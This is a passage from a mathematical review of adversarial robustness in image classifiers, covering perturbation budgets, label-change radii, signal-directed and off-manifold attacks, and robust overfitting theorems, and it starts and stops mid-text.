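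No such conversion exists for $\ell_0$, because the size of each change has no limit. Zhang and colleagues conclude that even an $\ell_0$ radius of 1 can cause a large robust error in the worst case. This is true of their synthetic data, where each class has its signal in a single coordinate and the attacker can set that coordinate to zero. If the signal were spread evenly over 1,024 coordinates, changing one of them would leave almost all of the signal intact. That change could still defeat a linear classifier, as Delgosha and colleagues showed, but not necessarily a better one.

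### Where the customary radii came from

The early radii were experimental choices. Goodfellow and colleagues used 0.007 for photographs and 0.25 for MNIST. Mądry and colleagues used 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10. Later papers largely kept these values, which makes their results easier to compare. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defences that Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues launched in 2020, ranks CIFAR-10 models at 8/255 in $\ell_\infty$ and 0.5 in $\ell_2$. For ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, it uses 4/255 in $\ell_\infty$.

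Researchers also reuse these numbers for new tasks. In *Fragile Reconstruction*, Jiang, Yi and colleagues (2026) used 8/255 to attack detectors of AI-generated images, where the signal is very different from the shape of a cat or a truck.

The usual justification for a budget is that people cannot see the changes it allows. Chen and colleagues defend the upper limit on the radius in their theorems by arguing that adversarial training should protect against changes that people can ignore, such as small, invisible $\ell_\infty$ changes. But in the human trials mentioned earlier, changes of size 8/255 were not reliably invisible. Visibility depends on the pattern of a change as well as its size, and a norm measures only size. Even an invisible change may remove the information that a classifier needs, if that information was invisible to begin with.

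### Distances between classes

A radius can also come from the data. If images from different classes are always at least $2r$ apart, some classifier labels every image correctly and keeps the same label everywhere within $r$ of it. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured these distances in standard image datasets. In CIFAR-10, the closest training images from different classes were about 0.21 apart in $\ell_\infty$. Half of that is about 27/255, more than three times the customary radius of 8/255. On this evidence, the classes are far enough apart for a classifier to be both accurate and robust at the customary radius.

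However, the distance between two images includes all their differences, and most of these may have nothing to do with the class. The synthetic data of Clarysse and colleagues, for example, has 1,000 dimensions, a signal of length 6 and noise of standard deviation 1. Two examples from different classes differ by 12 along the signal and by about 45 in the noise directions, so they are typically about 46 apart in $\ell_2$. Half that distance, 23, is too large to be a safe radius, because an attacker with a budget of 6 can erase the signal completely.

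The error arises because a finite sample contains few of the possible noise patterns. With enough examples, some pair from different classes would have nearly the same noise, and the measured distance would fall towards 12. No realistic sample in 1,000 dimensions is that large. The distance between classes in a dataset is therefore an upper limit on the distance between the classes themselves. How far it exceeds the true distance for photographs is unknown.

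### The label-change radius

When the signal is known, one can calculate how large a budget destroys it. If the two classes are equally common, their noise has the same distribution and the attacker can move both signals to the point halfway between them, then the attacked inputs have the same distribution for both classes. Any answer a classifier gives is wrong for one of the two classes, so its robust error is at least 50%. The label-change radius is the smallest radius that permits this.

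For signals $\mu$ and $-\mu$, the midpoint is zero and the label-change radius is $\|\mu\|_2$. In the model of Zhang and colleagues, the signals $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ have the same length $\|\mu\|_2$ but are orthogonal, so they are closer together. By Pythagoras, the distance between them is $\sqrt2\,\|\mu\|_2$, and the label-change radius is half of that:

$$\left\|\mu_+-\tfrac12(\mu_++\mu_-)\right\|_2=\tfrac12\|\mu_+-\mu_-\|_2=\frac{\|\mu\|_2}{\sqrt2}\approx 0.71\,\|\mu\|_2 .$$

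With $\mu_+=(3,\,0)$ and $\mu_-=(0,\,3)$, for instance, the midpoint is $(1.5,\,1.5)$, which is 2.12 from either signal.

The signal patch contains no noise in this model, so below this radius a classifier that looks only at that patch and picks the nearer of the two signals makes no mistakes, with or without an attack. The lowest possible robust error therefore jumps from zero to 50% as the radius passes $0.71\,\|\mu\|_2$.

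### What the vision-transformer theorems add

The label-change radius concerns the best possible classifier, whereas Zhang and colleagues study what a network learns when it is trained against attacks of a given radius. Their simplified transformer uses attention, which sets how much weight each patch gets in the output. In the table, $N$ is the number of training examples, $M$ is the number of patches and $d_h$ is the number of entries in the internal vectors used to compute attention. "Order of" means up to a constant factor that the theorems do not specify.

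| Radius $\tau$ | Condition on the data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Up to the order of $\|\mu\|_2/\log d_h$ | $N\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2$ is at least of constant order | Attention concentrates on the signal patch |
| Above that, up to the order of $\|\mu\|_2$ | $N\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2$ is at least of the order of 1 divided by the target training loss | Attention stays almost equal across patches, and training takes about $M$ times as long |
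| $\|\mu\|_2$ or more | None | Every classifier has a robust error of at least 25% |

At a small radius, as the network gives more attention to the signal patch during training, its other weights line up better with the signal, which in turn strengthens the attention. At a moderate radius, the perturbations cancel the signal patch's advantage before it builds up, so the network behaves like a linear classifier that averages all the patches. It can still learn, but it needs a stronger signal or more data.

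In both of these regimes, Zhang and colleagues prove that the network fits its attacked training data and that its robust error on new data is at most

$$\exp\!\left(-C\,d\,\mathrm{SNR}^2\Big(1-\frac{\tau}{\|\mu\|_2}\Big)^2\right)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{C\,(\|\mu\|_2-\tau)^2}{\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $C$ is an unspecified constant. The second form follows because $d\,\mathrm{SNR}^2=\|\mu\|_2^2/\sigma^2$. It resembles the error of the best linear classifier in the previous section, where the attack also shortened the signal by the whole budget.

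The midpoint argument limits the constants that the theorems leave open. At $\tau=0.8\,\|\mu\|_2$, with $d=1024$ and an SNR of 16, the quantity that multiplies $C$ in the exponent is over 10,000, so the bound is practically zero for any ordinary value of $C$. Yet no classifier can have a robust error below 50% at this radius. The second regime must therefore end below $0.71\,\|\mu\|_2$. This conflicts with the appendix, where Zhang and colleagues set out to prove the result for a radius that approaches $\|\mu\|_2$. Their failure theorem is correct but weaker than it could be, because the robust error already reaches 50% at $0.71\,\|\mu\|_2$.

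The budget's form lowers the limit further for a network with equal attention. Because the budget applies per patch, the attacker can change every patch by the full $\tau$. If the network averages $M$ patches, only one contributes signal but all of them contribute attack. The best weights point along $\mu_+-\mu_-$, and the signal's contribution along this direction is $\|\mu\|_2/(\sqrt2\,M)$, while the attacks on the $M$ patches average to $\tau$. Ignoring the noise, the classifier withstands the attack only if

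$$\tau<\frac{\|\mu\|_2}{\sqrt2\,M}.$$

With two patches, this limit is about $0.35\,\|\mu\|_2$.

An experiment by Zhang and colleagues fits this calculation. They trained a network on two-patch inputs at radii of 0.02, 0.1 and 0.5 times $\|\mu\|_2$. At 0.02, attention settled on the signal patch and the training loss fell to zero. At 0.1, attention stayed spread out and the loss fell to zero more slowly. At 0.5, the loss did not fall. Zhang and colleagues link this failure to their theorem for radii of $\|\mu\|_2$ or more, but the radius here was half that minimum and also below the label-change radius. A classifier that ignored the background patch would still have classified the perturbed inputs correctly. More likely, the network could not concentrate its attention and so remained exposed to attacks on both patches.

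The same experiment shows that the boundary between the first two regimes is a poor guide to choosing a numerical radius. Zhang and colleagues recommend a radius at most on the order of $\|\mu\|_2/\log d_h$. With this experiment's $d_h=512$, that expression equals $0.16\,\|\mu\|_2$, but attention had already failed to concentrate at 0.1. This is consistent with the theorem because the constant factor could be smaller than 1, but a practitioner who left the factor out would choose too large a radius.

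For real images, nobody knows $\|\mu\|_2$. Zhang and colleagues ran tests on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. They scaled each image to length 5, treated this as the signal strength and added random noise to set the SNR. Their attack radii were 5%, 1% and 10% of that length. Robust accuracy rose with the SNR and the number of examples, as the theory predicts. But the tests counted the whole image as signal, including the background, so the percentages don't measure the radius relative to the part of the image that determines the class.

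### Radius conditions for simpler models

Chen and colleagues studied linear classifiers under one budget for the whole input, with noise that also points along $\mu$. Their theorem requires the radius to stay below a fixed constant and below the margin of the training data, so that some linear classifier can still separate the examples under attack. It also requires

$$\|\mu\|_2^2\ \ge\ C\,\varepsilon\,\|\mu\|_q,\qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1,$$

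for a large constant $C$. With an $\ell_2$ budget, $q$ is 2 and the radius can be at most a fixed fraction of the signal's length. As $p$ grows and the budget approaches $\ell_\infty$, $q$ approaches 1 and the shape of the signal starts to matter. If the signal is spread evenly, $\|\mu\|_1=\sqrt d\,\|\mu\|_2$, and the radius can be at most a fixed fraction of each signal coordinate.

Chen and colleagues give a stricter condition under which the adversarial risk approaches the rate of wrong labels when $p>2$, a radius of the order of $\|\mu\|_2/d^{1/q}$. Suppose $d=10{,}000$ and an evenly spread signal has length 40. Each coordinate of the signal is then 0.4, but near $\ell_\infty$ the permitted radius is only about 0.004, up to a constant. The condition is sufficient but may not be necessary, so the risk might still approach that rate at a larger radius.

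The length of the signal, $\|\mu\|_2$, must also grow faster than $d^{1/4}$ but no faster than $\sqrt d$. The lower limit arises because the learned weights line up only partly with the signal. In the bound of Chen and colleagues, the attacker must overcome about $\|\mu\|_2^2/\sqrt d$ rather than the full $\|\mu\|_2$, which in the example above is 16 instead of 40, ignoring constants. The largest radius that a trained classifier can withstand may therefore be well below the label-change radius.

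Chen and colleagues tested this with 50 training examples, 10% of them mislabelled, and radii of 0.1 in $\ell_2$ and 0.01 in $\ell_\infty$. When the signal's length grew as $d^{0.3}$ or $d^{0.4}$, both the ordinary and the adversarial risk fell towards 10% as the dimension increased. When it grew only as $d^{0.2}$, both risks fell and then rose. The radii were small compared with the signal. At $d=200$ and a signal length of $d^{0.3}$, for example, the $\ell_2$ radius was 2% of the signal's length.

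*Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Wang, Zhang and Arora, 2024) extended this line of work to two-layer networks under a moderate $\ell_2$ budget. According to Zhang and colleagues, the paper also found that training against excessive perturbations produces a poor model. Unlike Chen and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues allow a radius for transformers that grows with the signal and has no fixed ceiling, and they do not need the signal to grow at a particular rate with the dimension. However, they assume that the noise never overlaps with the signal, which makes the task easier.

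### When an ordinary budget exceeds the signal

Jiang and colleagues used a customary radius to attack detectors that rely on a very weak signal. These detectors are meant to distinguish photographs from the output of diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. Each detector passes an image through part of a generative model, reconstructs it and measures the reconstruction error. This error tends to be smaller for generated images than for photographs, so the class signal is the difference between two small errors.

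Jiang and colleagues tested twelve detectors, one for each pairing of three detection methods with four image generators. An attack with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 lowered the accuracy of all twelve to nearly 0%. Half of the test images were real, so guessing would have scored 50%. The attack therefore reversed nearly every answer rather than only hiding the evidence the detectors used.

To explain this, they compared the change in a detector's features with the original length of those features:

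$$\rho(x)=\frac{\|\phi(x_{\mathrm{adv}})-\phi(x)\|_2}{\|\phi(x)\|_2},$$

where $\phi(x)$ is the reconstruction error that the detector extracts from image $x$. For DIRE, a method that compares pixels directly, the average was close to 0.9. The attack changed the residual by almost as much as its entire length. Photographs and generated images both leave residuals, so the part that separates them is probably shorter still.

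Adversarial training did not make DIRE robust. Its robust accuracy was 0% for three generators and 3.4% for the fourth, and its accuracy on unperturbed images was only 64% to 86%. After the same kind of training, LaRE², which works on a compressed version of the image, reached a robust accuracy of 23% to 39% for three generators and 90% for FLUX, the generator for which the attack changed its features least. Jiang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training can work only if the signal remains distinguishable from the perturbation.

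The pattern supports this explanation but does not prove it, since $\rho$ measures the length of the change and not its direction. A long change orthogonal to the signal could leave the class information intact. Another of their tests gives more direct evidence that the signal is weak. Diffusion purification, a defence that adds noise to an image and then removes it, lowered accuracy on unperturbed images to between 51% and 63%.

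In detecting generated images, the reasons for choosing a radius also lead to different conclusions. A perturbation cannot change whether an image came from a camera or a generator, so every attack is consistent, and a viewer may notice nothing wrong. A budget of 8/255 may be modest in terms of visibility here, but it is enormous compared with the strength of the signal.

### A cap on the total and a cap per pixel

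Budgets can also combine norms. Shirian and Vadaei (2026), in *Don't Waste the Noise*, limited the average absolute change per value to 4/255, which is an $\ell_1$ budget, and also capped the change at each pixel at around 12/255. An $\ell_\infty$ budget of 4/255 would allow the same total change, but an attacker could not exceed 4/255 at one pixel by changing another less.

A linear classifier with weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 shows how a per-coordinate cap limits an attacker who can change the input by 12 units in total. With a cap of 4, the best attack moves all three coordinates by 4 and lowers the margin by $4\times(0.6+0.3+0.1)=4$. With a cap of 6, it moves the first two by 6 and lowers the margin by 5.4. With a cap of 12, it uses all the units on the first coordinate and lowers the margin by 7.2. If the weights were equal, the margin would fall by the same amount under all three caps.

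Shirian and Vadaei tested ten image classifiers trained to be robust. They compared standard attacks with one that favours the pixels to which the classifier is most sensitive, under identical limits. On every classifier, the new attack's success rate was higher than that of the best standard attack, by 2.5 to 17.7 percentage points. On one ImageNet model, the new attack succeeded 54.9% of the time, compared with 37.2% for the best standard attack.

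The new attack did not change the image more in total than the standard attacks, but it placed 19% to 30% of its change in the most sensitive tenth of the image. The standard attacks placed about 11% there, almost the same as an even spread. With an average change of 4/255 per pixel and a typical cap of 12/255, a tenth of the pixels can hold only about 30% of the full budget, so the new attack was almost at this maximum on one CIFAR-10 model.

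These figures show where the classifier is sensitive, which is not necessarily where the class signal lies. They also depend on which attacks are compared, since a specialised $\ell_1$ attack was stronger in a separate comparison. Even so, a standard attack can badly underestimate robust error when the budget lets an attacker change some pixels more by changing others less. The concentrated attack also caused more perceptual distortion than the standard ones, although its average change was no larger.

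## Attacks confined to the signal direction

An attacker who can only move inputs along the signal cannot directly exploit the weight that a classifier puts on noise. Clarysse and colleagues prove that, with few examples, training against this attacker makes the classifier easier to defeat, even by the same attack with the same budget. This happens although the training prepares the classifier for the changes that matter most.

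### What signal-only training does to a linear classifier

The formal definition of a directed attack in Clarysse and colleagues compares the worst perturbation for a trained model with the worst one for a classifier that knows the truth. An attack is directed if the two line up for every model with a low error on clean data. In their linear model, where the first coordinate is $\pm r/2$ and carries the whole signal, the attacker may turn an input $x$ into any point of

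$$T(x;\varepsilon)=\{x+\beta e_1:\ |\beta|\le\varepsilon\},\qquad \varepsilon<r/2,$$

where $e_1$ is the unit vector along that coordinate. A classifier that reads only the first coordinate withstands all these attacks, so a perfectly robust classifier always exists.

Logistic regression trained for long enough approaches the max-margin classifier, which is the length-1 weight vector with the largest minimum margin on the training examples. Adversarial training with a budget $\varepsilon_{tr}$ solves the same problem after moving every training example towards the boundary by $\varepsilon_{tr}$.

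Write the weights as $(a,\,b\,v)$, where $v$ is a unit vector in the noise coordinates and $a^2+b^2=1$. The smallest margin on the attacked training examples is then

$$a\left(\tfrac r2-\varepsilon_{tr}\right)+b\,\gamma,$$

where $\gamma$ is the largest margin that the noise coordinates can achieve alone. Noise carries no information about the class, but when there are fewer examples than noise coordinates, some direction always separates the training labels by accident. The sum is largest when $a$ and $b$ are in the ratio of $r/2-\varepsilon_{tr}$ to $\gamma$, which gives the classifier

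$$\hat\theta=\frac{\big(\tfrac r2-\varepsilon_{tr},\ \gamma v\big)}{\sqrt{\big(\tfrac r2-\varepsilon_{tr}\big)^2+\gamma^2}} .$$

Training on signal attacks shrinks the first entry relative to the rest, because the attacks make the signal look weaker than it is without changing how useful the accidental pattern in the noise looks.

On new inputs, the signal-only attacker with a test budget $\varepsilon_{te}$ achieves a robust error of

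$$\bar\Phi\!\left(\frac{\big(\tfrac r2-\varepsilon_{te}\big)\big(\tfrac r2-\varepsilon_{tr}\big)}{\sigma\gamma}\right),$$

with $\bar\Phi$ the upper tail of the normal distribution, as before. This is the theorem of Clarysse and colleagues. If $n<d-1$, the robust error rises steadily with the training budget, whatever the test budget. The usual advice to train with the budget expected at test time is therefore wrong in this model, where the best training budget is zero.

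In an example with $r=12$, $d=1000$, $n=50$, $\sigma=1$ and a test budget of 4.5, the accidental margin $\gamma$ is roughly $\sigma\sqrt{d/n}=4.47$. Ordinary training gives weights whose signal and noise components are in the ratio 6 to 4.47. These weights are about 37 degrees from the signal, and their robust error is $\bar\Phi(1.5\times6/4.47)$, or 2.2%. Adversarial training with a budget of 4.5 changes the ratio to 1.5 to 4.47. The weights are then about 71 degrees from the signal, and the robust error is $\bar\Phi(1.5\times1.5/4.47)$, or 30.7%.

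These percentages depend on the training sample through $\gamma$. Clarysse and colleagues' bounds put $\gamma$ between 3.1 and 5.9 with 95% probability, so the robust error is between 0.2% and 6% after ordinary training and between 23% and 35% after adversarial training.

### Ordinary error and susceptibility

Clarysse and colleagues explain the result by comparing ordinary error with susceptibility, the share of inputs whose prediction some allowed attack can change, whether or not that prediction was right. Robust error can't exceed the sum of the two. In their account, adversarial training lowers susceptibility but raises ordinary error by more.

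The table gives the formula's results for the example above and for a weaker signal with $r=6$ and a test budget of 2.5, a setting that Clarysse and colleagues also simulate.

| Setting | Training budget | Ordinary error | Susceptibility | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $r=12$, test budget 4.5 | 0 | about 0% | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| $r=12$, test budget 4.5 | 4.5 | 2.2% | 30.7% | 30.7% |
| $r=6$, test budget 2.5 | 0 | 2.2% | 36.9% | 36.9% |
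| $r=6$, test budget 2.5 | 2.5 | 36.9% | 20.8% | 47.8% |

With the weak signal, susceptibility falls and the ordinary error rises sharply, as the paper describes. With the strong signal, both rise, and susceptibility accounts for nearly all of the damage. The paper allows for both patterns in its appendix and argues that the fall in susceptibility dominates when samples are small.

Adversarial training can raise or lower susceptibility, and the margins show why. In the example with $r=12$, it reduces the attack's effect on the margin from 3.6 to 1.4, because the classifier relies less on the signal. But the average margin on clean inputs also falls, from 4.8 to 1.9, and its standard deviation grows from 0.60 to 0.95. As a result, the average margin under attack drops from two standard deviations above zero to about half of one.

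### Sample size and the shape of the attack

Adversarial training does the most harm at intermediate sample sizes. With the same $r$, $d$ and budgets, it adds about 23 percentage points to the robust error at $n=10$, 29 at $n=50$ and 16 at $n=200$. The gap narrows at very small sample sizes because ordinary training also fails to find the signal. Beyond roughly $2d$ examples, the noise can no longer separate the labels by chance. Any weight on noise then lowers the smallest margin, so both kinds of training find the true classifier. In this model, training on signal attacks does at best as well as ordinary training.

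Clarysse and colleagues extend the theorem to small $\ell_1$ budgets. The best $\ell_1$ attack puts its whole budget on the coordinate with the largest weight, which is the signal coordinate here. Even after adversarial training in the example with $r=12$, the signal weight is about three times the largest noise weight, because the noise weight is spread thinly over 999 coordinates.

The extra tilt comes entirely from directing the training attack at the signal. An $\ell_2$ attacker lowers the margin of every unit-length weight vector by the same amount, so the best weights stay the same as long as the budget is below the training margin. Adversarial training with an $\ell_2$ budget of 4.5 would therefore return the ordinary classifier, 37 degrees from the signal.

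### Masks, shadows and motion blur

Clarysse and colleagues looked for the same effect in images, where they had to choose attacks that plausibly remove class information. On CIFAR-10, they let the attacker place a black 2×2 square anywhere in the image. They trained on 500 images, 50 per class, and tried every position of the square at test time.

| Network | Ordinary error, without and with adversarial training | Susceptibility | Robust error |
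|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet34 | 44% → 52% | 50% → 40% | 64% → 66% |
| ResNet50 | 45% → 53% | 47% → 45% | 62% → 68% |
| VGG11 | 40% → 48% | 43% → 34% | 55% → 63% |
| VGG16 | 41% → 50% | 48% → 42% | 60% → 65% |

All four networks did 2 to 8 points worse under attack, and here susceptibility fell each time. The results don't include a measure of spread across runs, so the 2-point gap for ResNet34 is weak evidence by itself. The two kinds of training also used very different amounts of weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The researchers tuned each kind for low robust error, so the results compare the best version of each method they found.

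Testing every mask position during training would take too long, so they used gradients to pick a few promising positions and kept the most damaging one. Considering more positions made the attack stronger and reduced susceptibility further, but it raised the ordinary error rate by more, so the overall result was worse. This is the reverse of the usual experience with adversarial training, where weak training attacks leave a network exposed to strong ones.

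Their other main test uses Waterbirds, a dataset of land birds and water birds pasted onto random backgrounds. One attack brightens or darkens the bird by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and another adds motion blur to it. Neither changes the background. With the lighting attack, adversarial training hurt below about 200 training images and helped above that. With motion blur, it hurt at 20 images and helped at 50. The harm is not limited to networks that have learned almost nothing, because these networks were pretrained on ImageNet, and Clarysse and colleagues report that ordinary training gave an error below 10% on unattacked images even at the smallest sample size in these comparisons.

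Stopping training early, when robust error on held-out images was lowest, narrowed the gap but did not close it. With 20 images and the lighting attack, robust error was 33.5% after adversarial training and 29.1% after ordinary training.

The clearest sign of the mechanism comes from a simpler experiment, in which Clarysse and colleagues trained logistic regression on 300 infrared images of two hand gestures, with square masks as the attack. Logistic regression has one weight per pixel, so the weights can be viewed as an image. After training with larger masks, more of the weight was on the background, and the robust error was higher.

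The image attacks match the linear theory only loosely. Darkening a bird changes the region that carries the signal, but it affects land birds and water birds alike, so it need not move either class towards the other along the signal direction. Adversarial training also has a benefit on larger image samples, whereas in the linear model the two methods only become equal.

Clarysse and colleagues also tested undirected attacks on Waterbirds, using an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.2 and an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 2/255. Here adversarial training lowered the robust error even on small samples. At 2/255, networks with ordinary training misclassified every attacked image. The researchers conclude that the harm is specific to directed attacks. But the two kinds of attack differ in size as well as direction. The directed attacks are visible and target the bird, while the norm-bounded attacks are very small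 and can take any direction. In the linear theorem, the harm comes from direction alone. A small attack that follows the signal, or a visible one that avoids it, would have tested the effect of direction more directly.

### Training attacks on the signal patch alone

Other theorists restrict the attacker to the signal during training but give it more freedom at test time. They want to explain robust overfitting, in which a network keeps improving on attacked training images while its accuracy on attacked test images stalls or falls. Li and Li report that on CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of 8/255, networks can classify more than 80% of clean test images correctly but only about 50% under attack. In their own experiments, robust accuracy on the training images rose from 64% to 99.6% as they made the network ten times wider.

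A classifier that is accurate on clean data can reach this state through memorisation, if it is modified to return each training image's label everywhere within the attack radius of that image. It then classifies attacked training images perfectly and remains accurate on clean test images, but it is as vulnerable as before to attacks on new images. Li and Li prove that a network needs only about $ND$ extra parameters to do this for $N$ images of dimension $D$. A truly robust network can, in the worst case, require a number of parameters that grows exponentially with $D$.

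This explains why memorisation is possible, but not why training would lead to it. To explain the latter, Li and Li analyse a two-layer network on their patch data, with the training attacker confined to the signal patch. They say this restriction makes the training process easier to analyse. At test time, the attacker may use the whole $\ell_p$ ball.

The training budget removes nearly all of the signal, leaving a fraction on the order of $1/\sqrt d$, ignoring logarithmic factors. The network raises its response to each patch to a power $q$. With $d=10{,}000$ and $q=3$, an attacked signal patch keeps 1% of its signal and produces about a millionth of its original response.

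Training then goes through three stages. First, the network learns enough of the signal to classify clean examples. Second, the signal weights almost stop growing, because the attacked examples contain too little signal to increase them further. Third, the network reduces the remaining high loss on those examples by memorising each one's noise patches, which the training attacker never changes. A new image has different noise, so the memorised patterns don't help once an attack has removed the signal. Li and Li prove that clean test error and robust training error both approach zero, while robust test error is at least about 50%.

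Their simulation illustrates this less well than it seems to, because its attack budget prevented any classifier from exceeding 50% robust accuracy. The signal length and the budget were both 10, so the budget equalled the label-change radius. The theorem assumes a slightly smaller budget, which leaves some signal for a better classifier to use. In the simulation, the network reached 100% robust accuracy on training data and 17.5% on test data, with 98.5% accuracy on clean test data.

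### A few examples that the network cannot learn

In *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung (2026) show that memorisation can also start from a small number of difficult examples. They study a form of adversarial training in which a student network learns to match a robust teacher's predictions, and in which a more robust teacher sometimes produces a worse student.

In their model, most training examples carry a signal $u$, but a few carry a different signal $v$ that the student cannot represent. The training attacker again changes only the signal patch. If every example carries $u$, the student learns it, its response to noise stays as small as at the start of training, and its robust test error approaches zero. If a few examples carry $v$, the student still learns $u$, but it can fit those few examples only by memorising their noise. Its robust test error is then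 at least about 50%, even on inputs that carry $u$.

The teacher sets the targets for the difficult examples. If its predictions on these examples have low confidence, training on them does little to make the student memorise the examples' noise, and Lee and Chung prove that this student is still robust when the other students have failed. If the teacher's predictions are confident, they act like ordinary labels and the student memorises the noise.

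The attack that defeats the student also differs from the one used in training. At test time, the attacker can change every coordinate of every patch by up to $\varepsilon$, and the proof uses this to add the memorised noise pattern to a new input. The linear example with $r=12$ shows how much harm such a mismatch can do. If the test attacker could use its $\ell_2$ budget of 4.5 in any direction, the robust error would be about 30% after ordinary training and 99.7% after signal-only adversarial training, while the true classifier would still make no mistakes.

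To look for such examples in CIFAR-10, Lee and Chung trained 60 models of each architecture, using six methods with ten random seeds each. All 60 ResNet-18 models misclassified the same 5,217 of the 50,000 training images at their most robust point in training. For WRN-34-10, a much larger network, the number was 1,559, which suggests that many of the images are difficult only for smaller networks. When Lee and Chung replaced up to 20% of a set of learnable images with these difficult ones, robust overfitting became worse under ordinary adversarial training and under a confident teacher, but not under an uncertain teacher.

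They also compared two teachers across five distillation methods. Robust accuracy fell by an average of 7.2 points between its peak and the end of training with the teacher that was confident on the difficult images, and by 0.5 points with the uncertain teacher. The teachers also differ in other ways, including architecture and training, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of confidence. The experiment that varied the share of difficult images is better evidence.

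### What the restricted training attacker leaves out

Lee and Chung describe signal-only training as an idealised setting and argue that a failure there must come from the teacher's guidance on the difficult examples. This would follow if a less restricted attacker during training could only make learning harder. But training against an attacker that can also perturb the background penalises weight on noise, which would discourage memorisation. In the linear model, signal-only training produces a worse classifier than training against an $\ell_2$ attacker with the same budget. The restricted setting may therefore make memorisation look easier than under ordinary adversarial training.

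The CIFAR-10 experiments use standard attacks on the whole image and still show robust overfitting, so it can occur without restricting attacks to the signal direction. It is still an open question whether the mechanism is the same, because neither set of theorems covers a training attacker that can change the noise patches.

The restriction also hides an attack that has nothing to do with memorised noise. Like the network of Cao and colleagues, the student in Lee and Chung responds to a copy of the signal in any patch, and it cubes each response. A test attacker can shorten the signal from $\alpha$ to $\alpha-\varepsilon$ and also paste an opposing signal of length $\varepsilon$ into each of the other $P-1$ patches. If the student uses only $u$, its margin is then proportional to

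$$(\alpha-\varepsilon)^3-(P-1)\,\varepsilon^3 .$$

With two patches, this becomes negative once $\varepsilon$ exceeds $\alpha/2$. The result that robust error approaches zero must therefore require a tighter bound than the $\varepsilon<\alpha$ given in the paper's summary of its conditions. Training against an attacker that can perturb only the signal patch never trains the network to ignore these copies.

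### Small attacks inside a signal subspace

With a single signal vector and two opposite classes, an attacker has to cancel the whole vector to defeat a classifier that uses only that vector. When each class contains many clusters, a much smaller change can be enough. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) studies data with $k$ clusters, each with its own mean and label. The means have length $\sqrt d$ and are nearly orthogonal, so clusters are about $\sqrt{2d}$ apart. The networks have two layers, use the ReLU activation, which replaces negative values with zero, and are trained without attacks.

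Frei and colleagues prove that these networks classify new data well but are not robust. A perturbation built from the cluster means, and much shorter than $\sqrt d$, changes their predictions, and the same perturbation works across test examples and trained networks. Other networks of the same type can only be attacked with a perturbation on the order of $\sqrt d$, but training does not find them.

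A linear classifier shows how such a short perturbation can work. Suppose the means $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_k$ are exactly orthogonal and cluster $j$ has label $y_j$. The max-margin weights for the cluster centres are $w=\frac1d\sum_j y_j\mu_j$, which give every centre a margin of 1. Since $w$ has length $\sqrt{k/d}$, the attacker needs a change of length only $\sqrt{d/k}$. For an input of class $+1$, the best choice is

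$$\delta=-\frac1k\sum_j y_j\mu_j ,$$

which subtracts a small part of every mean in the input's own class and adds a small part of every mean in the other class.

With $d=10{,}000$ and 24 clusters, 12 in each class, this change has length about 20. An input that starts at the centre of its own cluster ends up still about 137 from the nearest cluster of the other class, so a classifier that picks the nearest mean would not change its prediction. The attack lies entirely in the subspace spanned by the signals, but it barely reduces the evidence for the true class. It also isn't directed in the sense of Clarysse and colleagues. The worst attack on the nearest-mean classifier moves the input straight toward one opposing cluster, and only about 8% of the squared length of $\delta$ lies in that direction.

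Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, change the activation so that training finds a robust network. They replace the ReLU with a power of it, which makes many weak responses count for less than one strong response. A network with one unit per cluster illustrates the effect. Let unit $j$ contribute $y_j\max(0,\langle\mu_j,x\rangle/d)^p$. An attacker who weakens the input's own cluster signal and strengthens $m$ opposing ones equally needs a perturbation of length

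$$\frac{\sqrt d}{\sqrt{1+m^{2/p-1}}}.$$

For the ordinary ReLU ($p=1$), an attack that uses all 12 opposing clusters needs a length of about 28. With $p=3$, the same attack needs about 83. Moving straight towards a single opposing cluster is then shorter, at about 71, which is half the distance between the two centres.

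## Attacks confined to directions orthogonal to the signal

In the model $x=y\mu+\xi$, with equally common classes and equally strong noise in every direction, an input more probably belongs to the class whose centre is nearer. The difference between its squared distances to the two centres is

$$\|x+\mu\|_2^2-\|x-\mu\|_2^2=4\langle\mu,x\rangle .$$

A perturbation orthogonal to $\mu$ leaves this difference unchanged, however large the perturbation is. If it flips a correct prediction, the error comes from the classifier, because the input is no more likely to belong to the other class than before.

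This argument relies on the noise being isotropic. In the earlier example with $\mu=(2,\,2)$ and noise variances of 1 and 4, the evidence for class $+1$ is proportional to $2x_1+0.5x_2$. The change $(-1,\,1)$ is orthogonal to $\mu$ but lowers that sum by 1.5, so a good classifier should become less confident in class $+1$.

The error is clearest when natural inputs don't vary at all in the attacked direction. If $x$ and $x'$ are any two natural inputs in a subspace and $z$ is orthogonal to that subspace, then

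$$\|x+z-x'\|_2^2=\|x-x'\|_2^2+\|z\|_2^2 .$$

The perturbation moves $x$ away from every possible input of both classes.

### The signal direction and the data manifold

Some directions orthogonal to the signal stay within the data manifold, such as turning a cat's head. Far more lead off it, to images that no camera would produce. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, used principal component analysis, which ranks directions by how much the data vary along them. They found that 95% of the variance lies in 153 of 784 directions in MNIST and 216 of 3,072 in CIFAR-10.

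If all inputs lie in a subspace, so do the class means and the line between them. An attack perpendicular to the subspace is therefore always orthogonal to the signal, but an attack orthogonal to the signal can stay inside the subspace.

### Weights that training never changes

Melamed and colleagues prove that training leaves a network open to attacks off the subspace. Their network has $m$ hidden units and predicts the sign of

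$$N(x)=\sum_{i=1}^m u_i\max(0,\langle w_i,x\rangle).$$

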